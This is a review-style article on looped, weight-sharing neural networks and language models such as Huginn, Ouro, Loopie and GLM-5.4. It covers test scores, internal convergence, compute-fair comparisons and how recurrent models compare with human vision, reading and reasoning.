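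It is less clear that looping produced the planning. Guez and colleagues compared a network with nine separate layers, run once per move, with a network whose three layers ran three times per move. The nine-layer network learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of the harder levels, compared with 91.5% for the three-layer network. The nine-layer network was still recurrent, because it reused its weights from one move to the next. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with no recurrence. Looping seems to make this kind of planning easier to learn, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

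### Cycles in looped language models

Language models rarely have such well-defined steps, so researchers have mostly studied how their states change from loop to loop. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four models on school maths problems: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to use loops. They ran each model for 128 loops and measured how quickly its states approached their final values. The states settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, but kept drifting in Ouro.

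After a looped network settles, its state can still change from layer to layer within each loop. Suppose a block has two layers. The first halves a number and the second adds 1. Starting from 10, the results are 5, 6, 3, 4, 2, 3 and so on, approaching a cycle of 1, 2, 1, 2. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the model repeats the same cycle on every loop. Blayney and colleagues proved that a layer's attention must also settle as its input does.

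Before settling, the loops seem to be refining one answer more than carrying out successive steps of a procedure. In ordinary language models, some layers mainly mix information between positions, and the last ones mainly refine the prediction of the next token. In Ouro and Parcae, each loop goes through a similar full series of stages, much like a whole single-pass model. In the converted Llama, each loop repeats the middle stages. Huginn's stages don't resemble those of any known single-pass model, but its internal states become steadily more useful for answering science questions over the first ten or so loops, then stop improving.

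The evidence for refinement is indirect, though. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads and how well they could decode answers, but two loops can have similar results on both measures while working on different parts of a problem. Zhang and colleagues' warning also applies, since a settled cycle is not evidence of what the earlier loops did.

Stability affects how well a model predicts when it runs for more loops than it was trained on. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with up to 16 loops, controlling what fraction ρ of the old state each loop carries over directly. With ρ = 1, the whole state carries over. When that model ran for longer, its state kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse. With ρ = 0.25, less than a thousandth of a state remains by this route after five loops. That model settled, and its predictions stayed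 about equally good far beyond 16 loops. If each extra loop were another useful step, they should have improved. Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether settling in this way helps reasoning or restricts it.

Convergence therefore doesn't show that a network reuses a rule or follows a faithful sequence of steps. The Sokoban network reuses a rule without considering moves in order. The Fan-style network produced correct answers with m = 50 without showing the intended intermediate numbers. Wu and colleagues' networks settled on the right point whether they had moved one arrow or two per loop. To show that a network reuses a rule, researchers need to find the rule in the weights or show that it works on states swapped in from elsewhere. To show that the network follows a faithful sequence, they also need to show that the intended results appear in order and that each depends on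 the one before. For the looped language models, Blayney and colleagues demonstrate convergence in three of four cases, but not a reused rule or a faithful sequence.

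## Language models trained with loops

Most studies of looped language models compare test scores instead of tracing internal steps. The meaning of a score depends on which unlooped model the study uses for comparison.

### Three fair comparisons

Suppose a model has 12 layers and runs them twice. It can be compared with a model that runs 12 distinct layers once. Both store the same number of parameters, but the looped model does twice as much arithmetic on every token. This comparison favours looping, and if the looped model performs better, the extra depth may be the entire reason.

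Another fair comparison is with an unlooped model that has 24 distinct layers. It matches the looped model in effective depth and amount of computation, but has twice as many block parameters. It can therefore store more facts, which gives it an advantage on any test where memorization helps.

The remaining option is to match training compute. The 24-layer model does this if it reads the same amount of text as the looped model. A 12-layer model could also do it by reading twice as much text, or by having layers about 1.4 times as wide, since the arithmetic per token grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of their width. A developer with a fixed compute budget would choose the best of these designs, so this is usually the hardest test for looping.

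The equal-depth comparison shows whether reusing weights changes what a model learns, while matching training compute shows whether looping is worth the compute. A looped model could have an unusual preference for reasoning without being worth the compute, or the reverse.

### Tasks that need depth

Saunshi and colleagues began with three artificial tasks. In the first, a model adds as many as 32 three-digit numbers and gives only the total. In the second, called p-hop, the model starts from the last letter of a string and makes p hops. Each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current letter, then moves to the letter just after it. In "bdabca", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, and the b before that is followed by d, so two hops lead to d. The third task uses school-style maths problems written in symbols, where each quantity depends on others through up to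 four levels. Answers are remainders after division by 7, so guessing would score about 14%.

Here are the percentages of correct answers. The looped layer runs as many times as the distinct stack has layers.

| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers (depth 12) | 0.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 32 hops in 256 letters (depth 6) | 49.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
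| Maths problems (depth 8) | 24.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

One looped layer did almost exactly as well as a stack with 6 to 12 times as many block parameters. These tasks evidently need depth, and it hardly matters whether the layers share weights. But there was no sign that sharing weights improves the solution. The addition tests used no more numbers than the largest training problems, so they can't show whether the looped models had learned a more general rule.

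The p-hop result doesn't fit a step-by-step method either. A person would follow one hop at a time, but the looped layer ran only six times for 32 hops. Saunshi and colleagues prove that one layer can solve 32 hops exactly in seven loops, using a method that needs a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops.

### Twelve layers looped twice

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. The largest model had 24 layers and a billion parameters. The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The other columns in the table show average test scores in percent.

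| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Maths problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 distinct layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 distinct layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

Closed-book questions test memorised facts, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the information needed. The reasoning primitives are artificial tasks that a model must solve using the prompt, because memorised facts don't help.

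The looped model does better on every measure than a non-looped model with the same number of parameters. Compared with a non-looped model of the same depth, it does worse at text prediction and memorisation but better at maths and the reasoning primitives. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that looping gives language models an inductive bias towards reasoning.

They also compare models at the same perplexity by plotting test scores against perplexity during training. On closed-book questions, 12 layers looped twice and 12 distinct layers follow nearly the same line. On open-book questions and maths, the looped model scores higher than an unlooped one that predicts text equally well. However, the looped model in these plots is twice as deep. Depth alone might favour reasoning over memory, so the plots don't show that sharing weights is responsible for the higher scores.

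A comparison with the 24-layer model avoids this problem, because Saunshi and colleagues also trained other looped models with an effective depth of 24. Subtracting the 24-layer model's scores from theirs gives these differences, in percentage points:

| Looped model | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 2 loops | −1.9 | −3.1 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
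| 8 layers, 3 loops | −2.7 | −3.1 | −0.9 | +7.8 |
| 6 layers, 4 loops | −3.0 | −5.2 | +0.5 | +8.6 |
| 4 layers, 6 loops | −4.5 | −7.7 | −4.5 | +9.4 |
| 12 layers, only the middle 4 looped | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.0 | +9.0 |

On the reasoning primitives, every looped model beat the deeper stack, and the advantage grew as more of the depth came from repetition. This is good evidence that sharing weights itself helps with such tasks. The evidence for an advantage in maths is much weaker, because the advantage is large only for 12 layers looped twice. Looping the six-layer model raised its maths score from 17.7% to 29.8%, but the stack of 24 distinct layers scored 29.3%, so added depth can account for nearly all of that gain. On open-book questions, which Saunshi and colleagues count as reasoning, the looped models did consistently worse than the deeper stack.

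The last row suggests that looping does not simply trade memory for reasoning, and that how a model shares its weights can matter as much as the number of weights. The model in that row runs its first four and last four layers once and its middle four layers four times. It has the same number of parameters and the same depth as 12 layers looped twice, but its memory is almost as good as the 24-layer model's.

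Each additional loop improved accuracy by less. Saunshi and colleagues ran a four-layer block up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so each doubling of depth added about the same number of points. Adding distinct layers produced a similar curve. On the reasoning primitives, doubling depth with loops raised accuracy 1.19 times as much as doubling it with new layers.

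### Layers that are nearly the same

In their last experiment, Saunshi and colleagues separated similarity between layers from the loss of parameters. They trained the full 24-layer model with an extra term in the training objective that rewards each block of layers for having weights similar to the next block's. They measured similarity by the cosine between the blocks' weights, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction. With a strong reward and blocks of four layers, the cosine reached about 0.98 or more.

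This model has the same depth and number of stored parameters as the ordinary one. Its perplexity was about the same (7.38 against 7.40), but it scored higher on maths (36.4% against 29.3%) and on the reasoning primitives (57.2% against 47.5%). It also did slightly better on closed-book questions. Added depth can't explain these gains, and the small remaining differences between blocks were apparently enough to preserve the model's memory.

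With a reward one-tenth as strong, the maths score was only 31.6%, and the score on the reasoning primitives fell to 42.5%, below that of the ordinary model. So weakly rewarding similar layers did not reliably help. The experiments support the claim that looping favours some kinds of reasoning over recall of stored facts. They don't show that the models reason in ordered steps, because none of these scores depends on how a model reached its answer.

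### Huginn and the use of many loops

Huginn takes looping much further. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the prediction. With 32 loops, the average in training, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. About 1.5 billion of the model's 3.5 billion parameters are in the looped block.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* describes an attempt to train the block to learn a stable, repeatable update. Following the work on mazes, the researchers started the block from a random state and supplied the input again at every loop. They also varied the number of loops at random, usually below 32 but occasionally far above it. In other experiments, they gave the block the loop number, and the resulting models could not extrapolate to more loops. A block that receives the loop number can learn separate behaviour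 for each loop, which leaves it without a rule for loops it wasn't trained on.

The first two attempts failed despite shared weights and this training method. In the first, the model's hidden states became the same for every token. In the second, the model predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32, because it had learned early on to ignore the state from the previous loop. The developers solved this by changing how the layers normalise their values and lowering the learning rate. The second failure shows that a model can have a loop, and a training method designed for it, without learning a repeated procedure.

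The successful run used about 800 billion tokens, with a heavy emphasis on code and mathematics. Here are some of the final model's scores, in percent:

| Loops | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.0 | 84.8 | 36.1 | 18.6 |
| 8 | 32.5 | 91.5 | 45.1 | 22.0 |
| 16 | 34.4 | 93.6 | 48.7 | 24.0 |
| 32 | 38.2 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 38.8 |

ARC-Challenge and SciQ contain science questions, and OpenBookQA tests whether a model can apply elementary science facts. HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. SciQ scores stop rising after 16 loops, while HellaSwag scores rise by over 16 points between 16 and 32 loops. So the later loops can help a lot on a test that doesn't obviously require a chain of inferences. Part of the rise may reflect training, because a model that usually ran for far more than four loops got little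 training in giving good answers after four.

The developers report that Huginn can keep improving until it uses as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. That is about 32 loops, since 32 × 1.5 billion, plus 1.5 billion outside the loop, is about 50 billion. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens beyond the usual training range. Even running 50 or 64 loops would not cleanly test extrapolation, because training sometimes used many more loops than the average.

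Gao and colleagues say that Huginn should compete with a model of 112 billion parameters, which is 32 times its full size. That figure overstates the computation Huginn uses, because more than half of its parameters are outside the loop. Its developers estimate that training it took about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. The equivalent size is smaller for training than for running the model because training traces errors back through only the last eight loops.

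Huginn's scores are modest even by the lower figure. They are roughly comparable to those of the first OLMo-7B, an openly developed model with 7 billion parameters, and well below those of later OLMo models. Its training data may explain much of this. The newest OLMo model in the comparison had trained on 4 trillion tokens, five times as many as Huginn, and Huginn's developers had not tested their mixture of texts before training.

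Huginn is weak at maths despite its great effective depth. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) leaves out competition maths and a hard general-knowledge test with ten options per question because Huginn scores near chance on them. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested whether extra loops could replace written working on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With written steps, Huginn's accuracy was 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on the scoring rule. When instructed not to write out its reasoning, it scored far lower, however many loops it ran.

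### Ouro and stored knowledge

The Ouro models are smaller but trained on almost ten times as much text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both run their whole stack of layers four times.

After each loop, Ouro predicts the next token, and an exit gate estimates the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the overall chance of stopping is 0.2 after loop 1, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after loop 2, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 after loop 3. The remaining 0.2 is assigned to loop 4. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after loop 2, when the cumulative probability reaches 0.6.

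Training scores the prediction after every loop and weights each score by the probability of stopping there. On its own, this tends to push the model towards always using four loops. Later loops usually predict better at first, so the gate assigns them more probability, and they then get more training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues therefore reward the gate for spreading its probabilities across the loops. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another loop noticeably improves the prediction.

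This objective probably encourages a model to refine its prediction with each loop. It rewards a usable prediction after one loop and a better one after two, so a procedure that produces nothing until its last step would score badly on the early loops. Wu and colleagues found that scoring every step changed what a looped network did, which suggests that the choice of objective can affect the learned method as much as the loop does.

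Zhu and colleagues report that the two Ouro models match ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most tests. The Ouro models store far fewer parameters but don't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Gao and colleagues point out that four loops of a 2.6-billion-parameter model take about as much arithmetic as one pass through a 10.4-billion-parameter model. The ordinary models come from other developers and were trained on different data, so these results don't isolate the effect of looping.

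Their controlled experiments are more informative. Looped and unlooped models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 2.6 billion parameters can store about 5.2 billion bits no matter how many times it loops, while an unlooped model that uses the same computation per token could store about 20.8 billion. But looping greatly improved performance on tasks that require combining several facts. This agrees with Kohli and colleagues' finding that repeating a block lets a network use the same store of facts at more than one step.

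The split between storing and combining knowledge also explains why looped models do better than ordinary ones in some comparisons and worse in others. On a test of rare facts, a looped model should score lower than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation, because it has less room to store them. It may score higher on questions that require combining familiar facts, even though it can store less.

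There is less evidence on what Ouro gains from running more than the four loops it was trained with. Zhu and colleagues found that its responses to harmful requests became safer with more loops, even beyond four, but safer responses don't necessarily involve better reasoning. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's internal states keep drifting when it runs for longer.

### Loopie and equal training time

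Gao and colleagues set out to make looped models outperform models without loops at equal training compute. They acknowledge that using N times the compute to train a model with N times as many parameters has usually worked better than looping N times. Their larger model, Loopie-20B-A2B, is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 2 billion of its roughly 20 billion parameters.

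Gao and colleagues began with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers of width 2,048 and 30 billion parameters. Halving the layers and running each one twice takes about the same amount of arithmetic, but it halves the number of intermediate results that training must keep in memory. Each processor can therefore work on twice as many sequences at once, which makes better use of the hardware. They used the time this saved to train a larger looped model, with 27 layers of width 2,304.

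The final looped model takes about as long per training step as the ordinary one, but does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic (27 × 2 × 2,304² compared with 48 × 2,048²). Comparing models at equal training time is sensible for someone paying for hardware by the hour. It is less suitable for measuring what shared weights contribute, because the looped model is also wider and slightly deeper, with 54 layer applications instead of 48.

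In a run of 800 billion tokens, Loopie trailed the ordinary model until about 600 billion and then stayed ahead. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with four smaller pairs, whose ordinary models ranged from 0.15 billion to 1 billion parameters, and the looped model did better in every pair. Looping can therefore be a competitive use of compute, at least when it makes training more efficient and training lasts long enough.

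These wins aren't clear evidence that looping helps reasoning in particular. Gao and colleagues report the average of eight tests, which cover science, general knowledge, reading and common sense, and none is devoted to maths. The average could combine a gain on reasoning with a loss on memory, or it could reflect a general improvement from the extra width and computation. The finished version of Loopie is no better as evidence about the loop, because its training added another 2 trillion tokens of worked answers and instructions, followed by reinforcement learning on maths problems.

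The order in which Loopie repeats its layers also matters for the comparison with human steps. If its layers are A, B and C, Loopie runs them as AABBCC, whereas Ouro would run them as ABCABC. In a test with the smaller Loopie model, the AABBCC order started slightly behind and overtook the other after about 1.2 trillion tokens. But although this order lets each layer refine its own result once, the model doesn't return to the first layer with the result of a complete pass. A person applying the same rule to the next card does go back to the beginning with what they have worked out.

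Gao and colleagues use two loops in Loopie because the second loop brought the largest gain and the gains from further loops shrank quickly. Nanbeige4.2-3B also uses two loops, so neither model loops more on longer problems.

### GLM-5.4

Looping has also been used in a much larger commercial model. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, with about 750 billion parameters and 28 layers that run twice. Z.ai says that it performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but the company had not published full test results at the launch.

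OhmyNews' *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"* reports Z.ai's figures for a smaller experiment, in which looping raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition for school students, from 19.17 to 30.42, while training compute rose by about 10%. If these scores are percentages, the model went from about six correct answers to about nine out of 30. OhmyNews also reports that GLM-5.4 uses 10% to 15% fewer output tokens, and attributes this to reasoning moving from the written text into the network.

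The 30-billion-parameter experiment appears to compare models with equal parameter counts. The looped model runs more layers for each token, so the result doesn't show whether adding distinct layers would have helped as much. Z.ai says that memory tasks benefit from more parameters and reasoning tasks from more effective computation. That explanation relies on depth and doesn't require shared weights to have any special effect.

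Transformers normally store vectors for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that a looped model usually needs a separate set of these vectors for every loop. Memory use then grows with the number of loops, and so does the time per token. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari* describes Z.ai's solution for running layers twice. The second pass reuses the first pass's stored vectors for distant text and stores new ones only for nearby text. It also reuses the first pass's choice of which positions to attend to.

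These savings may limit what the second pass can do. Suppose an answer requires finding a name in a long document and then looking up that name elsewhere. If the second pass can attend only to the distant positions that the first pass chose, it may be unable to search for the name. Later layers in the first pass could still do the second lookup, so this limit is possible but has not been demonstrated.

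Early independent results don't support the idea that GLM-5.4 needs to write less than other models. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes on the KingBench 4 test, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens. Z.ai acknowledges that the model tends to reason for too long. A looped model can therefore still depend heavily on written reasoning, although the comparison doesn't isolate how looping affects the length of GLM-5.4's answers, because the two models differ in many other ways.

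### Looping from the start or converting later

Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by taking GLM-5, an ordinary model that had already finished its main training, and training it further with repeated layers. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), reports that the company did this because looped models trained from scratch had done worse than ordinary ones with the same compute. DonanımHaber instead reports that converting an ordinary model did better than training a looped model from scratch with the same compute.

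Only the first version conflicts with Gao and colleagues, who trained Loopie from scratch and found that it beat an ordinary model. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of equal compute, since Loopie matched the ordinary model in time but did about 42% more arithmetic per token. The length of training could matter too, because the looped model was still worse after 500 billion tokens in Gao and colleagues' main comparison. The order of the layers is another possible cause, because repeating each layer immediately makes training more efficient than repeating a large block.

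The second version is compatible with Loopie's success. Conversion takes less compute than training a looped model from scratch, because the model does most of its learning with a single pass through its layers and repeats layers only near the end of training, rather than on every token.

The two routes also differ in how much shared weights can shape what a model learns. In a model that loops from the start of training, every update has to produce weights that work on each pass. A converted model learned most of its skills when each layer ran only once, so sharing can influence them only during the additional training. If such a model improves quickly at maths, the most likely explanation is that its existing layers make good use of more depth, not that looping has led it to learn a new procedure.

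Z.ai could test this by giving the second pass its own copy of the 28 layers, then training this model and the looped one for the same additional time. The two models would start with identical behaviour and equal depth, but only the looped one would have to keep the same weights in both passes. If the model with separate copies did as well at maths, depth would explain the gain. If it did worse, that would be evidence that sharing weights helps. Saunshi and colleagues obtained this kind of evidence by making layers similar, but in models hundreds of times smaller.

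## Comparisons with human behaviour and the brain

Looping can improve a model's maths scores through methods that no person uses, so showing that a looped model is human-like requires data from people. Three claims are easy to confuse: that brains are recurrent, that recurrent models predict human data better than single-pass models do, and that recurrent models reason as people do when they deliberate.

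Much of the evidence comes from vision and is relevant only to the first two claims. People recognise most objects in a fraction of a second and can't report any steps, whereas adding a column of numbers takes them much longer and they can usually describe how they did it.

### Why brains might reuse their circuits

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call the evidence for recurrence in the primate brain unequivocal. Neurons in the visual cortex form cycles within local circuits, and most connections between areas run in both directions. The timing of neural responses also points to recurrent processing. Researchers can disrupt what people see by intervening when returning signals reach a visual area.

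The purpose of this recurrence is less clear, because single-pass networks do very well at recognising objects. One possibility is that a single pass through the visual system does most of the processing, and recurrent signals only adjust it, for example by directing attention. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue instead that recurrence gives the brain a better method, because it can spend longer on a difficult image, combine what the eyes detect with what it expects, and improve a guess over several steps.

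Recurrence saves space in the brain, since a circuit that did the same computation in a single pass might be too large to fit in an animal's head. The smaller recurrent circuit also uses less energy and has fewer connections for genes or experience to specify.

This saving doesn't depend on the circuit applying the same rule each time. Wu and colleagues' looped networks performed different computations on different loops, and a brain could do the same. So the brain's recurrence is weak evidence that recurrence leads to step-by-step reasoning. Imitating the brain's structure doesn't guarantee a benefit, since HRM's brain-inspired hierarchy made little difference to its ARC-AGI scores.

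### Extra time for difficult images

If recurrence helps the brain recognise objects, primates should beat single-pass networks on some images, and those images should take the brain longer to recognise. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*. They looked for images that people and monkeys recognise easily but AlexNet, an early single-pass network, does not. For comparison, they also chose images that all three recognise easily.

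They then recorded activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Enough information to identify the object appeared there about 30 milliseconds later for the difficult images than for the easier ones. Single-pass networks of moderate depth predicted these late responses poorly, while recurrent networks and much deeper single-pass networks both predicted them better. The late responses therefore seem to reflect extra processing, which a model can supply through either loops or more layers.

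Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, made a similar comparison using recordings of human brain activity. Recurrent networks captured how activity changed across several visual areas better than single-pass networks with the same number of parameters. This supports the second claim, though the recurrent networks' greater effective depth might explain some of the advantage.

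*Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision* (Spoerer et al., 2020) compares a recurrent network with human behaviour. The network stops once the entropy of its answer, a measure of uncertainty, falls below a threshold. The entropy is 1 bit if the network gives two categories a 50% chance each, and about 0.08 bits if it gives one 99% and the other 1%. A stricter threshold makes the network run longer and answer more accurately, much as people can choose to be quick or careful.

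Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte report that this one network roughly matched the accuracy of three single-pass networks of different sizes when it used the same average amount of computation as each. Recurrence thus made the network more flexible, but not more accurate for the same amount of computation. Spoerer and colleagues also found that the network's stopping times predicted human recognition times for the same images better than several single-pass models did. This is more direct evidence for the second claim because it concerns human behaviour.

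### Response times from a recurrent network

A stopping time depends on the threshold that the researchers choose. Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, avoid choosing one by measuring uncertainty over the whole run:

$$\xi = \int_0^T \epsilon(t)\,dt$$

Here $\epsilon(t)$ is the network's uncertainty at time t, and T is the length of the run. If the uncertainty over four steps is 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 1.8. If it is 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the total is 3, which predicts a slower human response. Training used only the correct answers, not human response times.

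They applied this to four tasks. The network had to judge whether two dots lie on the same object, which of two baskets a ball will land in after bouncing off ten planks, whether a path connects two points in a maze, and whether a scene is natural or built by people.

| Task | Network's accuracy on new images | Correlation with human response times |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots | 98% | 0.31, when both are on the same object |
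| Falling ball | 84% | 0.31 |
| Maze | 99% | Not tested |
| Scenes | 73% on the images people saw | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.31 means the measure accounts for about 10% of the variation in human response times, and 0.19 for about 4%. Human times vary for many reasons unrelated to the image, so even a perfect model would account for less than 100%. But these percentages are low enough that people and the network could still work quite differently.

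On the two-dot task, the network's activity starts at the dots and gradually spreads until it fills the object. The network's uncertainty lasts longer when the dots are further apart, when they lie in a narrow part of the object, and when the route between them is curved. People are also slower over longer distances and through narrow regions, and researchers think human attention spreads over the object in a similar way.

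On mazes, the network matches human behaviour only in part. The network's output stayed uncertain for longer when the connecting path was longer (a correlation of 0.84), and other experiments have found that longer paths slow people down too. Junctions also slow people down, but Goetschalckx and colleagues found no sign that they slow the network. They suggest that the network may be able to explore any number of routes at once.

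The timing results don't show that recurrence is necessary, because Goetschalckx and colleagues didn't compare them with times from a single-pass network. Single-pass convolutional networks had failed on harder versions of the two-dot task. A vision transformer succeeded, but the researchers left it out of the timing comparisons because it has no biological counterpart and, in their view, no dynamics to measure.

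### Recurrent models can make less human errors

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2024), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural networks of visual recognition*, compared people's errors with those of 13 networks. The people and networks sorted images into eight categories. The researchers had altered the images in 16 ways, by adding clutter, hiding parts of the objects or scrambling the images to varying degrees. These kinds of changes seem to make the brain rely on recurrent processing.

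Adding recurrence generally improved accuracy, but it also made the networks larger. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.74, and the most accurate network was VGG16, a single-pass network with 134 million parameters. The recurrent networks had between 1.6 and 53 million parameters.

The researchers then checked whether the same treatments were difficult for people and networks. Recurrent networks matched people's pattern of difficulty more closely than their single-pass counterparts did, but VGG16 matched it best, with a correlation of 0.85. Size again seemed to explain most of the differences.

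The results were worse for recurrence when the researchers looked at which kinds of object each network mistook for others. In both families that included recurrent versions, the basic single-pass network matched people's pattern of mistakes better than the recurrent ones did. A network can therefore find the same images difficult as people do but make different mistakes on them.

The experiment may have favoured single-pass networks because people saw a second image straight after each object. This technique, called backward masking, may cut recurrent processing short. If so, people's errors may partly reflect what the brain does without recurrent processing. Maniquet and colleagues also note that other studies have found recurrent networks to be better at predicting brain activity. They suggest that recurrent networks could be better models of the brain but worse models of behaviour.

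### Reading word by word

Recurrent networks seem a natural model of reading because people take in words in order and remember earlier ones imperfectly. A recurrent network also takes in words in order, and it compresses everything it has processed into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier word. Recurrence here means applying the same circuit to each successive word, so these comparisons don't directly test models that repeat the same layers over depth.

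Most studies compare people's behaviour or brain activity with a language model's *surprisal*, which is −log₂ p for a word that the model gives probability p. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly. These words also produce a larger N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

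Merkx and Frank (2020), in *Human Sentence Processing*, trained small transformers and recurrent networks, each with about 9.6 million parameters, on the same 85 million words. They compared the networks when they were equally good at predicting the next word. Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Revenge of the Fallen?*, compared much larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, on 12 sets of human data. These were Pythia, a family of transformers, and two newer kinds of recurrent model, RWKV and Mamba.

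| Human measure | Merkx and Frank | Michaelov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| N400 | Transformer better | A recurrent model best on all six datasets |
| Time per word when readers press a key for the next one | Transformer better, mainly on longer sentences | Mixed |
| Eye movements | No difference late in training | Transformer generally better |

The two newer recurrent models partly explain the conflicting findings on the N400. Both were designed to train efficiently at a large scale, and Mamba learns which information to keep in its state. Older recurrent networks may therefore have been weak models of people because of their particular designs.

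Skill at predicting text also affects the comparison. Larger models fitted the human data better on four of the six N400 datasets but worse on most of the reading-time datasets. The worse fit to reading times may arise because larger models predict some words well that slow people down. Mamba predicts text better than a Pythia model of the same size, while RWKV predicts it worse, so matching models by size can give a different ranking from matching them by skill. When Michaelov and colleagues compared models of equal skill, the recurrent models' lead on the N400 was less clear.

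The text people read also matters. All six N400 experiments used sentences written to make certain words more or less predictable. Only one reading-time experiment used such sentences, and it was the one where larger models fitted the data better and recurrent models usually did best. The others used ordinary passages.

The evidence that recurrent models predict the N400 better than transformers is also statistically weak, because Michaelov and colleagues compared only 14 models on each dataset. None of the differences between designs was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They conclude that the choice between a transformer and a recurrent network usually matters less than the model's size or predictive skill.

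Even if one model clearly matched human data better than another, this would reveal little about reasoning steps. Surprisal depends only on the final probability of each word, so two models that give the same probabilities get the same score, however they compute them. Merkx and Frank suggest that transformers may do well because people understand sentences partly by retrieving earlier words that match a cue, which resembles attention. If so, transformers would resemble people in this respect without having recurrence over a hidden state.

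### Changes of mind within a single pass

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, examined the internal processing of models as well as their final probabilities. They tested 18 language models and two vision transformers, none of them looped, and treated progress through the layers of a single forward pass as a kind of time.

Many people asked for the capital of Illinois think of Chicago before they remember Springfield. The researchers used the logit lens to see which answer a model rates as more likely after each layer. Suppose the log odds of Springfield over Chicago after each of four layers are −0.5, −2, 0.3 and 1. Chicago leads by as much as 2 before Springfield takes a lasting lead at layer 3.

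On questions with a tempting wrong answer, models generally took more layers to settle on an answer. OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, tended to favour the tempting wrong city in its middle layers and then the correct one. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the wrong city throughout, while the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, favoured the correct one throughout. However, on logic problems with conclusions that conflict with common beliefs, models did not shift more strongly between answers across their layers than on other logic problems.

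The researchers then compared these measures with people's accuracy, response times, deleted keystrokes and mouse movements. Measures of how the answer develops across layers often improved predictions based on the final layer alone, and also improved those based on a middle layer. The results extended to object recognition in the vision transformers, a kind of model that Goetschalckx and colleagues had excluded for lacking dynamics.

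Many combinations of model, measure and task predicted almost nothing about people, so the improvement was far from general. Hu and colleagues also compare summaries of the whole process and don't claim that a particular layer corresponds to a particular moment in human thought. But their results show that an untied network can have internal timing that resembles people's. A study would need to show that a looped model predicts people better than an untied one does before crediting the loop with human-like timing.

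### Human-like generalisation through training

People who learn a new word can usually combine it with words they already know. If "dax" means a red dot, "lug" means a blue dot and "dax fep" means three red dots, most people will guess that "lug fep" means three blue dots. This is called systematic generalisation, and critics have long argued that neural networks can't do it reliably.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught an ordinary transformer to generalise systematically by changing its training. They gave it a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented rules. Because the rules kept changing, memorising them didn't help, and the transformer had to work them out from a few examples each time. On new tasks it was about as accurate as people who had seen the same examples.

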